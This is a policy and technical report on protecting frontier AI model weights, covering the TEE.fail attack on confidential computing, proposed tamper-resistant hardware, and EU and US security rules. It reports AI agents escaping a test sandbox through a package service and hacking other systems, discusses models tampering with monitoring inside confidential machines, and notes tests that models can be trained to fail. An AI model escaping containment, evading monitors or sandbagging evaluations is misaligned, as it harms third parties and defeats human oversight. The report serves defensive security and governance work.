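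The TEE.fail attack, disclosed on 28 October, works on the DDR5 memory of current servers. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe extracting attestation keys from Intel machines that Intel's own system rated as fully up to date, which let them sign false reports for SGX and TDX. They also extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's newest server processors. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, while earlier work had put the price of such a setup at about $170,000.

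The attacker needs physical access to a machine to fit the device, and must also compromise the operating system's kernel (Schneier, 2025, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*). Few outsiders could do both in a well-guarded data centre, but a corrupt technician with administrator rights might.

Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from another computer as if it came from their own, together with a forged Intel report. Applications accepted both and ran without any TEE protection while appearing secure. The attack did not break the encryption inside NVIDIA's accelerators.

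The worst result for a frontier developer would be its key server sending an attacker the key to a model's weights. If the server accepted any genuine Intel processor, the attacker could achieve this without entering the developer's data centre. They could buy a processor, extract its attestation key in private and use that key to impersonate a protected machine. They would still need a copy of the encrypted weights, but they could then decrypt it.

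Chuang and colleagues recommend checking a machine's location or accepting only specific processors known to be in secure places. The second option suits a developer that owns its servers, because the developer can record each processor on delivery and reject all others. An attacker would then need physical access to one of those machines, which guards and two-person access rules can help prevent.

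Intel and AMD do not plan to fix the problem in existing products. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) restates that its technology is not meant to stop such physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and announces no mitigations. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel considers it impossible to fix the problem with a processor update.

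*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces TEE.fail and Battering RAM to the same weakness. Under a given key, the CPU always encrypts identical data at the same memory address to the same ciphertext, so an observer can tell when data repeats. Intel's earlier technology for personal computers varied the ciphertext with each write, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow. *TEE Anchor* concludes that waiting for a hardware fix is unrealistic as of 2026.

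The vendors' position is defensible because they had already stated this limit and data centres can control physical access. But readers can easily miss the limit in descriptions of the technology. Asad and Grunseid, for example, say that confidential computing keeps out attackers with physical access. After TEE.fail, a developer should assume that it does not reliably keep them out. The SL5 draft standard calls for accelerators that withstand physical attack, and some research designs remove the need for the developer to trust the CPU.

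Attackers may not always need physical access. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's technology, cites a 2026 paper on using software alone to extract the secret behind the attestation keys of Milan, an older generation of AMD processors. If that result holds, guards would not prevent the attack, and a developer should stop accepting attestations from those processors.

### A protected model can still misbehave

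A TEE limits what the host can do to a workload, but not what the workload can do over connections it has permission to use. OpenAI's July agents could have sent the same requests to the package service from inside TEEs and escaped through the same flaw. Attestation would have correctly confirmed that the approved software was running, because it does not measure a model's behaviour.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) treats confidential computing separately from rules for what AI agents may access. The more than 20 experts and leaders consulted for the paper ranked access rules third among the most important security priorities and confidential computing fourth.

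Confidential computing can make containment harder. With an ordinary virtual machine, security staff can examine the memory from outside, even if a model has taken control of everything inside. A confidential virtual machine is designed to prevent such outside inspection. The developer has to either run its monitoring software inside the machine, where a misbehaving model might tamper with it, or inspect the traffic entering and leaving the machine, which the model may have encrypted.

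A TEE does not prevent the host from stopping a program or switching off the machine, so *PAL*M* leaves denial of service out of its list of threats. The host's ability to do this is a drawback for a bank that rents a server, but it is useful to a developer that wants to stop a dangerous agent.

Attestation can also indirectly help contain a model. A developer could release the key for its weights only to an approved inference engine, such as one that includes OpenAI's Control Room check. A model that sent the encrypted files to an outside server would then be unable to use them there. This works only if the model's code runs outside the virtual machine that holds the decrypted weights, because an agent that can execute commands in that machine is already inside the TEE.

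The agent's sandbox therefore needs a boundary that protects the systems outside it from the code inside. An ordinary virtual machine, like those OpenAI puts around its sandboxes, provides one because the hypervisor, the program that manages virtual machines, controls which memory, devices and networks that code can reach. A confidential virtual machine also has a hypervisor that can restrict the code, but it adds privacy that a developer has little reason to give an untrusted agent.

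A second boundary should be outside the server's main processor, so that a model that breaks out of its virtual machine does not also control the network. Rubin racks include BlueField-4, a separate processor for networking and security. StorageReview describes it as a single point of control for isolating large AI systems. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that NVIDIA's DOCA software can separate networks, enforce access rules and detect threats on BlueField-4 at up to 800 gigabits per second.

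Even this boundary enforces only the rules people give it. If the rules allow connections to a vulnerable package service, BlueField will let them through. The SL5 draft's air gap and physical cap on outgoing data depend less on people anticipating every misuse.

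## Proposed hardware that does not trust the host

Commercial confidential computing on accelerators depends on the CPU's TEE, which researchers defeated in 2025 with cheap equipment. Several proposals would remove the developer's need to trust the CPU. Ascend-CC does this with new firmware on an existing accelerator. The secure weight module would be a new, sealed device for running finished models. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs) could also restrict how an accelerator's owner uses it, including what the owner trains.

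### An accelerator that locks out its host

*Ascend-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) modifies the firmware of Huawei's Ascend 910A accelerator so that the accelerator controls access to its own memory, which the host can normally read.

With Ascend-CC, the host copies encrypted weights and inputs to the accelerator and tells it to start. The accelerator then removes the host's access to that memory and decrypts the contents only after its memory manager confirms the removal. When the model finishes, the accelerator encrypts the output and lets the host read only the encrypted version.

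Locking the memory is not enough, because the host also writes the accelerator's list of tasks. A model runs as a sequence of small programs, such as one that multiplies two matrices. A malicious host could add a task that copies some of the weights into a user's results, or replace one program with another.

To prevent this, the model's owner uses a secret key to calculate a code from the programs in their correct order. The user whose data the model will process then uses a second key to authenticate that code and the programs' memory addresses. The accelerator, which shares both keys, repeats the calculations and stops if the results differ. None of this relies on the CPU's TEE, so a forged Intel attestation like those in the TEE.fail attack would not help an attacker.

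Dhar and colleagues found that the prototype generally slowed versions of Llama with 7 to 13 billion parameters by less than 0.1%. A much smaller model, GPT-Neo, was 16% slower with inputs of 50 tokens but only 0.9% slower with about 2,000, because the security steps add a fixed amount of time, which is a smaller share of the total when the model has more to calculate. Loading GPT-Neo took 50–71% longer, but a model is loaded only once per session.

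These results are limited evidence about frontier models. The tests covered inference for one request at a time, and the accelerator's 32 gigabytes of memory cannot hold a model with 70 billion parameters. A frontier model would need many accelerators, with protected connections between them. Frequent weight updates during reinforcement learning would also be slower, since refilling the accelerator's memory would take between 5 and 20 seconds at the decryption speeds Dhar and colleagues measured.

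The security analysis is informal and leaves out side channels, which are indirect leaks through timing or power use, for example. A developer would still have to trust the accelerator's maker, as with NVIDIA's confidential computing. Dhar and colleagues think the design would suit other accelerators, but an American developer would need NVIDIA or Google to adopt it.

### A sealed module for model weights

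Gekker and colleagues describe a secure weight module that would remove much more software. It would store the weights and do all the model's calculations inside a tamper-resistant boundary, with no operating system, drivers or general-purpose instructions. Outsiders could use it only through a small set of requests built into the hardware. Today's best TEE systems rely on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights.

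The module would hold the weights in memory that can be written only once. Inputs, intermediate results and outputs would have a separate memory area, and fixed connections would prevent weights from moving into it. An independent monitor would raise an alarm if the chip did anything other than a valid operation. Because the device would be simpler than a commercial accelerator, engineers might be able to prove mathematically that parts of it work as intended.

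The idea resembles the hardware security modules that banks use, which compute with a secret key without revealing it. But those modules contain fairly simple chips, and cryptographers spent decades making sure that their outputs reveal nothing about the key. A language model's outputs always reveal something about the model, so distillation would still be possible.

Gekker and colleagues suggest returning less information about each token, adding noise, watching for suspicious patterns of questions, and withholding the model's reasoning. Any monitor that reads the reasoning would then have to run inside the device, as with the SL5 draft's enclaves.

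This design suits inference because a finished model's weights do not change. Training changes the weights at every step, which a write-once store does not allow. Researchers also need to change their programs, inspect the model's internal activity and find out why a run failed, and the module is meant to prevent most of this. A company could put a model in such a module for internal deployment, but every earlier checkpoint would need other protection.

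### A second processor that checks the work

A flexHEG would put an accelerator, or a small group of them, in a secure enclosure with a simpler chip called a guarantee processor. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) sets out the idea and is the first of three reports commissioned by ARIA, a British research funding agency.

The guarantee processor could certify facts about a workload, such as that a training run stayed below a certain size, without revealing the model or the methods. It could also enforce rules by stopping the accelerator when a workload breaks them. One rule could require the device to encrypt weights before they leave, so that only certain other devices can decrypt them. A bribed engineer could then steal the file but could not run it elsewhere.

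Petrie and Aarne (2025) explain in *Part II* of the series how the guarantee processor could determine what the accelerator is doing. In the version they consider most robust, everything that enters or leaves the accelerator passes through the guarantee processor. The developer's software declares each operation, such as a matrix multiplication, and the processor recalculates a random sample of the results to check the declarations. The processor, or software that combines the records of many processors, then checks whether the declared operations follow the rules.

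Petrie and Aarne estimate that each accelerator would add about 10 kilobytes per second to the record, so a cluster of 100,000 would produce a gigabyte every second. The processors would therefore have to summarise their own parts of the record, and researchers still have to work out how to do this for complicated rules.

### What hardware could enforce during training

The most developed example is a limit on the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Laws and policies often use this total as a rough measure of the model's capability. Accelerators in a cluster exchange results, so adding up their totals would count some work twice. Suppose one accelerator performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to another, which performs 1,000 more, bringing the total to 3,000, and sends it back. If the first accelerator added that 3,000 to its own 2,000, it would record 5,000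 operations, though only 3,000 took place.

Petrie and Aarne avoid this by having each guarantee processor keep a separate entry for every accelerator that contributed to its data. The processor sends this list with any results, and the receiving processor keeps the highest figure for each accelerator. The sum of the entries is the number of operations that could have influenced the result. For a million accelerators, the list would take only about 30 megabytes.

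A developer could try to evade the limit by stopping a run, saving a checkpoint and loading it into a new run as ordinary data. To prevent this, the processor would accept large amounts of outside data only if an auditor had approved it or had seen it at least a set time earlier, perhaps three months. With a three-month delay between runs, a developer limited to a tenth of the desired operations per run would need more than two years to finish training. The rule would also affect honest developers, who often load new data and restart from checkpoints after hardware failures.

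Hardware could also require regular capability tests and stop a training run if the model scored above a threshold. This would apply OpenAI's idea of a Critical threshold without relying on managers to act on the result. However, Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a reliable way to stop developers from training a model to do badly on the tests. Other possible rules include preventing risky types of model from using more than a small amount of computing power, and requiring several governments to approve a large run.

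*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a cruder check that doesn't require access to a developer's code. Inspectors would allow fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips but only a very slow connection to anything outside. The chips could still run a model that answers users' questions, but they could not efficiently exchange the large updates needed to join a bigger training run. Like the cap in the SL5 draft, this relies on text being much smaller than weights.

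None of these checks can reliably determine how a result will be used. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model that searches for software flaws, where the hardware can't distinguish someone who plans to repair the flaws from someone who plans to exploit them. A flexHEG would probably have had the same difficulty with OpenAI's July tests, since finding and exploiting flaws was the approved task. A rule could require a signed safety case before a large RL run, but the hardware could check only the signature, not whether the argument was sound.

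### How the designs compare

| | Ascend-CC | Secure weight module | FlexHEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maturity | Working prototype for small models | Concept, probably several years from production | Detailed proposal and a prototype that measures power use |
| Performance cost | Usually under 0.1% in Llama tests | Target of less than 10% | Target of 1–2% added cost, or about 5% if regulation requires it |
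| Dependence on chip makers | They must change and sign the firmware | Someone must design a new accelerator | Lower if added to existing servers, high if built into the chip |
| Resistance to physical attack | Encrypts data entering and leaving, but ignores side channels | Meant to resist the most capable states | States can probably defeat today's best enclosures |
| Flexibility for researchers | No debugging tools, and programs fixed in advance | Very little, as it only runs finished models | Depends on the rules and on how often the checks are wrong |

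The performance figures are not directly comparable, because only those for Ascend-CC are measurements. Petrie and Aarne's targets are rough guesses at what developers would accept. They calculate that encrypting all traffic between accelerators could use about 3% of an H100's computing power, though dedicated encryption hardware might reduce this.

Physical protection is the hardest part of both sealed designs. An enclosure has to let out as much as 1,200 watts of heat from each chip without giving an attacker a way in. If its sensors detect tampering, it could erase its keys or permanently destroy the accelerator, so a false alarm would be expensive. Technicians could not open it to replace a broken part, so Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators, which would raise the cost.

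Gekker and colleagues cite estimates from leading firms that tamper resistance against state attackers will take 18 months to four years to develop. For verification alone, an enclosure that merely shows signs of tampering may be enough, since an attacker who had to open thousands of them would probably leave traces. Petrie and Aarne think developers could add such enclosures to existing data centres within one to three years.

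FlexHEGs could come in stages. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Petrie and Aarne favour modifying the network card, which already handles traffic between servers. They think a project costing $10 million to $100 million could lead to deployment in two to four years if integration is easy. If the processor has to be part of the accelerator, they expect the new chips to take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace the old ones in frontier training.

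The goal of deploying flexHEG at large scale by 2027 now looks very optimistic. In April 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox* still described it as a proposal and pointed out that older chips would keep running for years with few or no guarantees. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) suggests starting with the counters already in accelerators, which record things such as operations and power use. These could support domestic rules when companies cooperate, while sealed processors would be for international agreements, where the parties trust each other less.

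For a frontier developer, Ascend-CC's approach is the most useful in the near term. It needs no new chips, and chip makers are already working on its main missing piece, protected connections between accelerators. The secure weight module could eventually offer better protection for finished models. Of these designs, only FlexHEGs could prove to outsiders how a company trains its models, but they would do so by giving other people some control over the company's computers.

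### Who would control the rules

*Resourced Authority: A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) places governing authority in the key that signs an accelerator's licences. FlexHEGs could work this way. To make owners install new rules, Petrie and Aarne propose that each accelerator stop working unless it regularly receives a licence, perhaps every three months. Each licence would specify the oldest version of the rules the accelerator may still use. Receiving a licence would not require an internet connection, so air-gapped sites could use the system too.

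Whoever signs the licences could therefore shut down a company's or a country's research. A government could use this power against a political opponent or a foreign competitor, and so could a thief who stole enough signing keys. Petrie and colleagues admit that a worldwide system would have "significant potential for abuse".

The main proposed answer is to divide the power. A device would accept new rules only if a set number of parties, such as four out of five governments, had signed them. Anyone could inspect the design, and outsiders could examine randomly chosen chips for hidden backdoors. The mechanism that destroys a chip after tampering would be separate from the guarantee processor, so nobody could trigger it remotely.

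Requiring more signatures makes it harder to impose a bad rule but easier to block a licence. If licences also needed four signatures out of five, two governments could stop every accelerator by refusing to sign. One remedy is to guarantee a minimum level of use, perhaps at reduced speed, that nobody can revoke. Petrie and Aarne warn that a generous minimum would weaken the rules, and that nobody could repair a security flaw in it without the owners' cooperation.

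Dividing the signatures would also leave countries unequal. Petrie and colleagues note that a state able to make its own chips could gradually leave an agreement by producing ordinary ones. States that import all their chips would not have this option, so the rules would bind them more tightly than they bind the countries with the most power over AI.

Petrie and colleagues' other answer is to use flexHEGs only for verification. The hardware would certify what a company had done, and governments would respond through ordinary laws and treaties. They argue that this would give states no new coercive power. That is convincing only if the processor has no means of stopping the accelerator, because otherwise a later update could let the system be used for control.

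A developer could avoid most of these problems by setting the rules for its own accelerators. It could require encrypted weights and a record of every large run, and let outside evaluators check the certificates. The developer could change the rules at any time, but the evaluators would see any change if each certificate listed the rules in force at the time.

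## European Union rules on model security

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties that developers cannot relax, unlike the rules they set for their own hardware. Any company that sells a sufficiently powerful general-purpose model in the EU must protect it, wherever the company is based. However, legislators designed the Act mainly for products on the market, and lawyers disagree about how much of it applies to a model before it is sold.

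### What the Act requires

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) applies its strictest model rules to general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

Article 55 gives the providers of these models four duties. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it, and assess and mitigate its systemic risks. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. Finally, they must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The article doesn't define "adequate" or identify the attackers the protection should stop.

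Recitals explain a law's articles and help courts interpret them, but create no duties of their own. Recital 115 mentions accidental leakage, unauthorised release, circumvention of safety measures, cyberattacks and theft. It suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and data sets, and controlling both digital and physical access. It therefore covers more than RAND's security levels, which deal only with the theft of weights. The protection should last for the model's entire life cycle, though only "if appropriate".

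Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model reaches the computing threshold or it becomes known that the model will. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, would pass the threshold in about three days. The developer would know that when it reserved the cluster, so the two weeks could begin before training does. The Commission may therefore learn of a model months before its release. But the developer does not have to wait for a reply, and the notification does not show that the model is secure.

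### The security commitment in the Code of Practice

Independent experts wrote a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, that companies can use to demonstrate compliance. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, and its opening principles say that appropriate measures will often have to at least match the state of the art.

Each signatory must define a security goal that identifies the attackers its defences should stop. These must include outsiders who do not work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects. The goal must also take account of what the company's models can do now and are likely to do later. An appendix lists measures for reaching the goal.

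| Area | Main measures in the Code | Closest RAND level |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of unreleased weights | A register of every device and place that stores them, and alerts if someone copies them to an unmanaged device | SL2 |
| Storage and transport | Encryption | SL1 |
| Weights in use | Confidential computing, as appropriate | SL4 |
| Access | Only necessary people and software, with regular audits and limits on output rates | SL3 |
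| Human insiders | Background checks and training in how to recognise threats | SL3 |
| Models as insiders | Sandboxes, and checks for tampering in training data | Not covered |
| Assurance | Outside security reviews, simulated attacks, bug bounties and tests of staff integrity | SL2 to SL3 |

Every security goal must cover roughly the attackers that RAND's SL3 should stop, which are criminal groups and insiders. The Code does not explicitly require protection against states. But a leading developer could hardly claim to expect no state attacks, so the AI Office could reasonably ask for an explanation if its security goal left them out. The Code's list of measures includes nothing like the isolated network that RAND requires at SL5.

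The insider requirement is also loose because the Code does not specify how skilled the insiders must be. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 standard. A company could write the same exclusion into its security goal and argue that the goal still covers insiders.

A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, which is sensible because data centres differ. It may also introduce measures in stages as a model becomes more capable, so an early checkpoint needs less protection than a nearly finished model. However, a signatory that misjudges how fast a model is improving will add protection too late. The commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights are publicly available. For other models, it lasts until the signatory publishes the weights or securely deletes them, so a model that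 is no longer in use still needs protection while its weights are stored.

The Code already has measures for a model that acts as an insider, which puts it ahead of the SL5 draft standard in this respect, but the measures are modest. It suggests virtual machines and isolated code execution to stop a model from copying itself out, but sets no test that a sandbox has to pass. OpenAI's containers probably fit this description in July 2026, when its agents escaped through the package service.

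Those agents attacked other people's systems rather than stealing their own weights. The Code addresses this kind of harm through its rules on systemic risk, which cover cyberattacks and loss of control. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may continue to develop or use a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. Anthropic has signed the Code, but its own current policy is less strict as written, because it requires a delay only in certain competitive situations. The difference may be small in practice, since each signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

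Outside reviews have a similar weakness. The Code gives companies considerable freedom in how they test their defences, so two signatories could both report an outside review even if only one let the reviewers try to steal the weights.

### Who has signed, and what the others must show

According to Soares (2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*), Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the Code. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety and security chapter, the one relevant to model security. Meta has not signed any of it.

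Meta still has to meet the Act's requirements. The European Commission's *General FAQ* allows companies to demonstrate compliance through "alternative adequate means". One option in the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) is a gap analysis, in which the company compares its own measures with those in the Code. Companies that do not sign can also expect more requests for information. The Code affects these companies too, because it is the obvious standard for judging their alternative measures.

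### Do the duties apply during training?

The Commission's guidelines treat a model's life cycle as beginning with its large pretraining run. If a model qualifies as general-purpose, its provider's duties apply from the start of that run, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that later development by the same company, before or after release, is part of the same life cycle.

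Several parts of the Act, however, suggest that it does not cover research or pre-market development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market or put into service. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Article 2(6) also excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research.

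The answer therefore depends on what the company does with the model.

| Situation | Argument that the duties apply | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A company tests a model that it already sells in the EU | The duties cover the whole life cycle | Few, if it is legally the same model |
| A company trains a model that it later sells in the EU | The life cycle began with pretraining | Article 2(8) excludes earlier development |
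| Staff use a model that is never sold | Internal use can count as market placement | The use may have no link to the EU |
| A company only runs experiments with a model and never sells it | A loss of control could affect the EU | The Act may not treat it as a general-purpose model |

For a model that the company later sells, the Commission has the better argument. Article 55 expressly mentions risks from a model's development, and the notification rule would make little sense if the Act did not cover models still in training. Recital 97 adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", although the next sentence again excludes models used only for research and development before release.

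The Commission's reading gives weaker protection than a rule that clearly applies from the first day of training. Suppose a thief copies a checkpoint in April and the developer plans to release the model in July. If the release goes ahead in the EU, the Commission can argue that the security duty already applied in April. If the developer cancels the release because of the theft, the developer can argue that the model never reached the market and that it had no duty to protect it. A company with poor security could therefore be in a better legal position if it cancels the release than if it goes ahead.

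The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the AI Act, believe the current rules do not apply to research, testing or development. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier disagrees, saying the Commission can enforce the law from the testing phase if a provider suffers a loss of control that affects the EU's internal market, for example through a cyberattack.

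Regnier's position is appealing as policy, because the owner of a hacked server suffers the same harm whether or not the model is on sale. The text of the Act supports it less clearly. Article 2(8) has an exception for testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. OpenAI's July test did reach the real world once the agents were online, but an escape does not fit that definition well.

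The internal research model that caused most of the damage at Hugging Face is the hardest case, because OpenAI never planned to release it. If it came from the same pretraining run as a model on sale in the EU, the Commission could treat both as one model with a single life cycle. Otherwise, the Commission would have to show that the Act covered the research model separately. Nothing OpenAI has published appears to establish whether the research model shared a pretraining run with a model on sale in the EU.

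### Models used only inside the company

The AI Act is more likely to cover internal deployment than pure experimentation. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, concludes that the Act can apply when a company uses a model internally, but accepts that the question remains open.

His most convincing argument starts with Article 3(11), which defines "putting into service" to include supplying an AI system "for own use in the Union". A company that gives its staff in Paris an internal coding agent has therefore arguably put that agent into service. Under Recital 97, when a company builds its own model into a system it puts into service, the model should count as placed on the market. This second step is essential because the security duty in Article 55 applies to models, not systems.

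Most internal deployment would meet these conditions, because a model is of little use for real work until the company connects it to tools, code and data. Pistillo also warns that if internal models were exempt, the Act could cover internal systems built on weaker, specialised models but not those built on the most capable ones.

He also argues that a company's use of a model in its own business counts as placing it on the market. This stretches the ordinary meaning of the words, as he acknowledges, and would remove most of the difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service. The Commission's guidelines give his argument some support, since their examples of market placement include a model used for internal processes.

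Recital 97 exempts models used for purely internal processes only if those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A model that schedules meetings might qualify, but one that writes the code for the company's next commercial model probably would not.

The exemption for scientific research is harder to interpret, because the Act doesn't define scientific research. The Act does distinguish it from product-oriented research, so Pistillo looks to the EU's chemicals law, which makes a similar distinction. Under that law, scientific research uses less than one tonne of a substance a year in controlled conditions, while product-oriented research can take place in a pilot plant or at full production scale.

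For AI, this suggests considering the scale and purpose of the work. Researchers sometimes train a small model to misbehave so that they can study the behaviour safely, which Pistillo considers scientific. He considers work product-oriented if it aims to use accelerators more efficiently or to develop reinforcement learning methods that fix weaknesses in current AI systems. Neither criterion is reliable, because scientific work can be enormous in scale, as with the Large Hadron Collider, and a discovery made for its own sake may be used in a product the following year.

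Article 2(6) applies only if science is a model's sole purpose, so OpenAI's long-horizon model would probably not qualify. It disproved a conjecture in geometry, which is plainly science, but it also looked for faster ways to train a language model. Such mixed use would probably also disqualify nearly any model that a frontier developer gives to its whole staff.

The Act's geographic limits may leave a larger gap than the research exemption. If only staff in California use an internal model and none of its output reaches the EU, most of Pistillo's arguments no longer apply. The Act also covers foreign systems whose output is used in the EU, but an inspector would struggle to trace internal research results across borders. A developer could avoid much of the uncertainty by keeping its newest model away from its European offices until release, though this would not reduce the risk of its agents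 hacking people.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, with extra time for models already on the market. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. Under Article 101, the maximum fine for a model provider is €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 7% limit often quoted in press reports applies to prohibited uses of AI.

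The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. That week, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that leading developers had to provide information on cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

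Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One covers security against physical, human and AI-related threats, outside evaluations, and monitoring of models after release. The other covers copyright and summaries of training data. It went to more than 30 companies, so that figure is not a count of the companies asked about security.

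Mondaq calls the requests legally binding, although Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Despite that title, Article 101, as adopted in 2024, allows the Commission to fine model providers that fail to comply with a request or that give incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) points out that a request does not mean the Commission has found a breach.

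OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their summer incidents before announcing them publicly, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays an October Euronews report that the AI Office requested information about the incidents from both companies because it considered the documents they had already disclosed insufficient. It is unclear whether these were the August requests or later ones. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from tests.

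The Commission does not appear to have announced any fine or finding of a breach over model security by early December. Four months is a short time for a first case under a new law, particularly one whose scope a company would probably challenge in court. The answers to the requests could still be useful, because they should give the Commission details of these companies' defences that outsiders rarely see. The public may learn little, as the Commission has declined to describe what it has received.

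Staffing is another constraint. The AI Office grew by 38 people in the summer, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), and The New Indian Express puts its total staff at around 125. Benifei thinks that is far too few. The office deals with many subjects besides security, and testing a frontier developer's defences requires specialists whom the developers also want to hire.

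Access may be a harder problem than staffing. The New Indian Express reports that the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos because of US export control orders, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again. If the Commission must wait months for an announced model, it can hardly expect to inspect an unannounced checkpoint in an American data centre. For now, the Commission's most practical way to use the Act before a model's release is probably to follow each training notification with detailed questions about who can access the weights, what the model can reach, and who has tried to break in.

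## United States rules on security before release

The United States has no federal law like the EU's AI Act, but for almost 15 months a presidential order clearly covered security during training. How far the EU's rules apply at that stage is still disputed.

### The 2023 duty to report on training

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. Section 4.2 required the Commerce Department to demand regular reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models" (Code of Federal Regulations, *EO 14110*, 2024). These are large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health.

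Each company had to start reporting before its model existed. It had to report its training plans, including how it protected the training process from tampering by sophisticated attackers. It also had to report who held the model's weights, how it protected them from theft, and how the model performed in tests for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to copy itself.

The reporting requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. The 10²⁶ threshold was ten times the EU's, so the cluster of 100,000 accelerators that would pass the EU threshold in about three days would need about a month to reach it. Owners of very large clusters also had to report their location and computing power.

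The order set no minimum level of security. A developer with poor defences could have complied by describing them accurately.

The Commerce Department sent its first mandatory survey to developers in January 2024. That September, its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024). The rule would have required companies to notify the Bureau every quarter of any large training run planned for the next six months, then answer its questions within 30 days. A company planning a run for 1 October would have had to give notice by 15 April, so the Bureau could have known about the company's security by early summer. The rule's definition of training included reinforcement learning, the stage at which OpenAI's models later reached the internet.

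The rule would have placed only a small burden on companies. The Bureau expected it to affect no more than 15 companies and take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two months' work for one person. This estimate covers only paperwork, but the rule would not have required any company to buy better security.

Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, criticized computing thresholds. They are a crude measure because a model's capabilities also depend on its training methods. If better methods kept halving the computing power needed every eight months, then three years later a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using about one twenty-third of the computing power. A fixed threshold would still cover the leading developers, who keep using more computing power, but would miss companies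 a few years behind them.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) explains why governments use computing power as the measure anyway. A company knows roughly how much computing power it will use before training starts, whereas governments often learn what a model can do only after training, when someone may already have stolen it. This is a good reason to use computing power to decide who must report, but a weaker reason to use it to decide how much protection a model needs, because testers can measure capabilities during training.

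Secrecy was a more serious difficulty. The Defense Production Act, the law behind the rule, generally prohibits publishing what companies submit, so the public would have learned little. The Bureau would also have held descriptions of every leading developer's defences, which would have been valuable to foreign intelligence agencies. It recognised that the information was extremely sensitive and asked for advice on storing it. The Bureau could have left the most detailed documents with the companies and sent inspectors to read them there. The Act allows inspections of premises, but the proposed procedure relied on emails and written answers.

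President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This removed the instruction that the proposed rule depended on.

### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer protects unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

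This clause suits the period before release better than the EU's does, because it clearly applies to unreleased models and covers both insiders and tampering. The law also covers models that aren't for sale. The internal research model that caused most of the damage at Hugging Face would be covered if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations.

SB 53's weakness is that each company decides what to promise in its framework. Because the law makes these promises binding, companies have a reason to promise less. A company takes on legal risk if it commits to stopping attacks by leading state agencies, but almost none if it commits to "appropriate" controls. It can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic could still have narrowed its ASL-3 standard under this rule, but it would have had to explain why.

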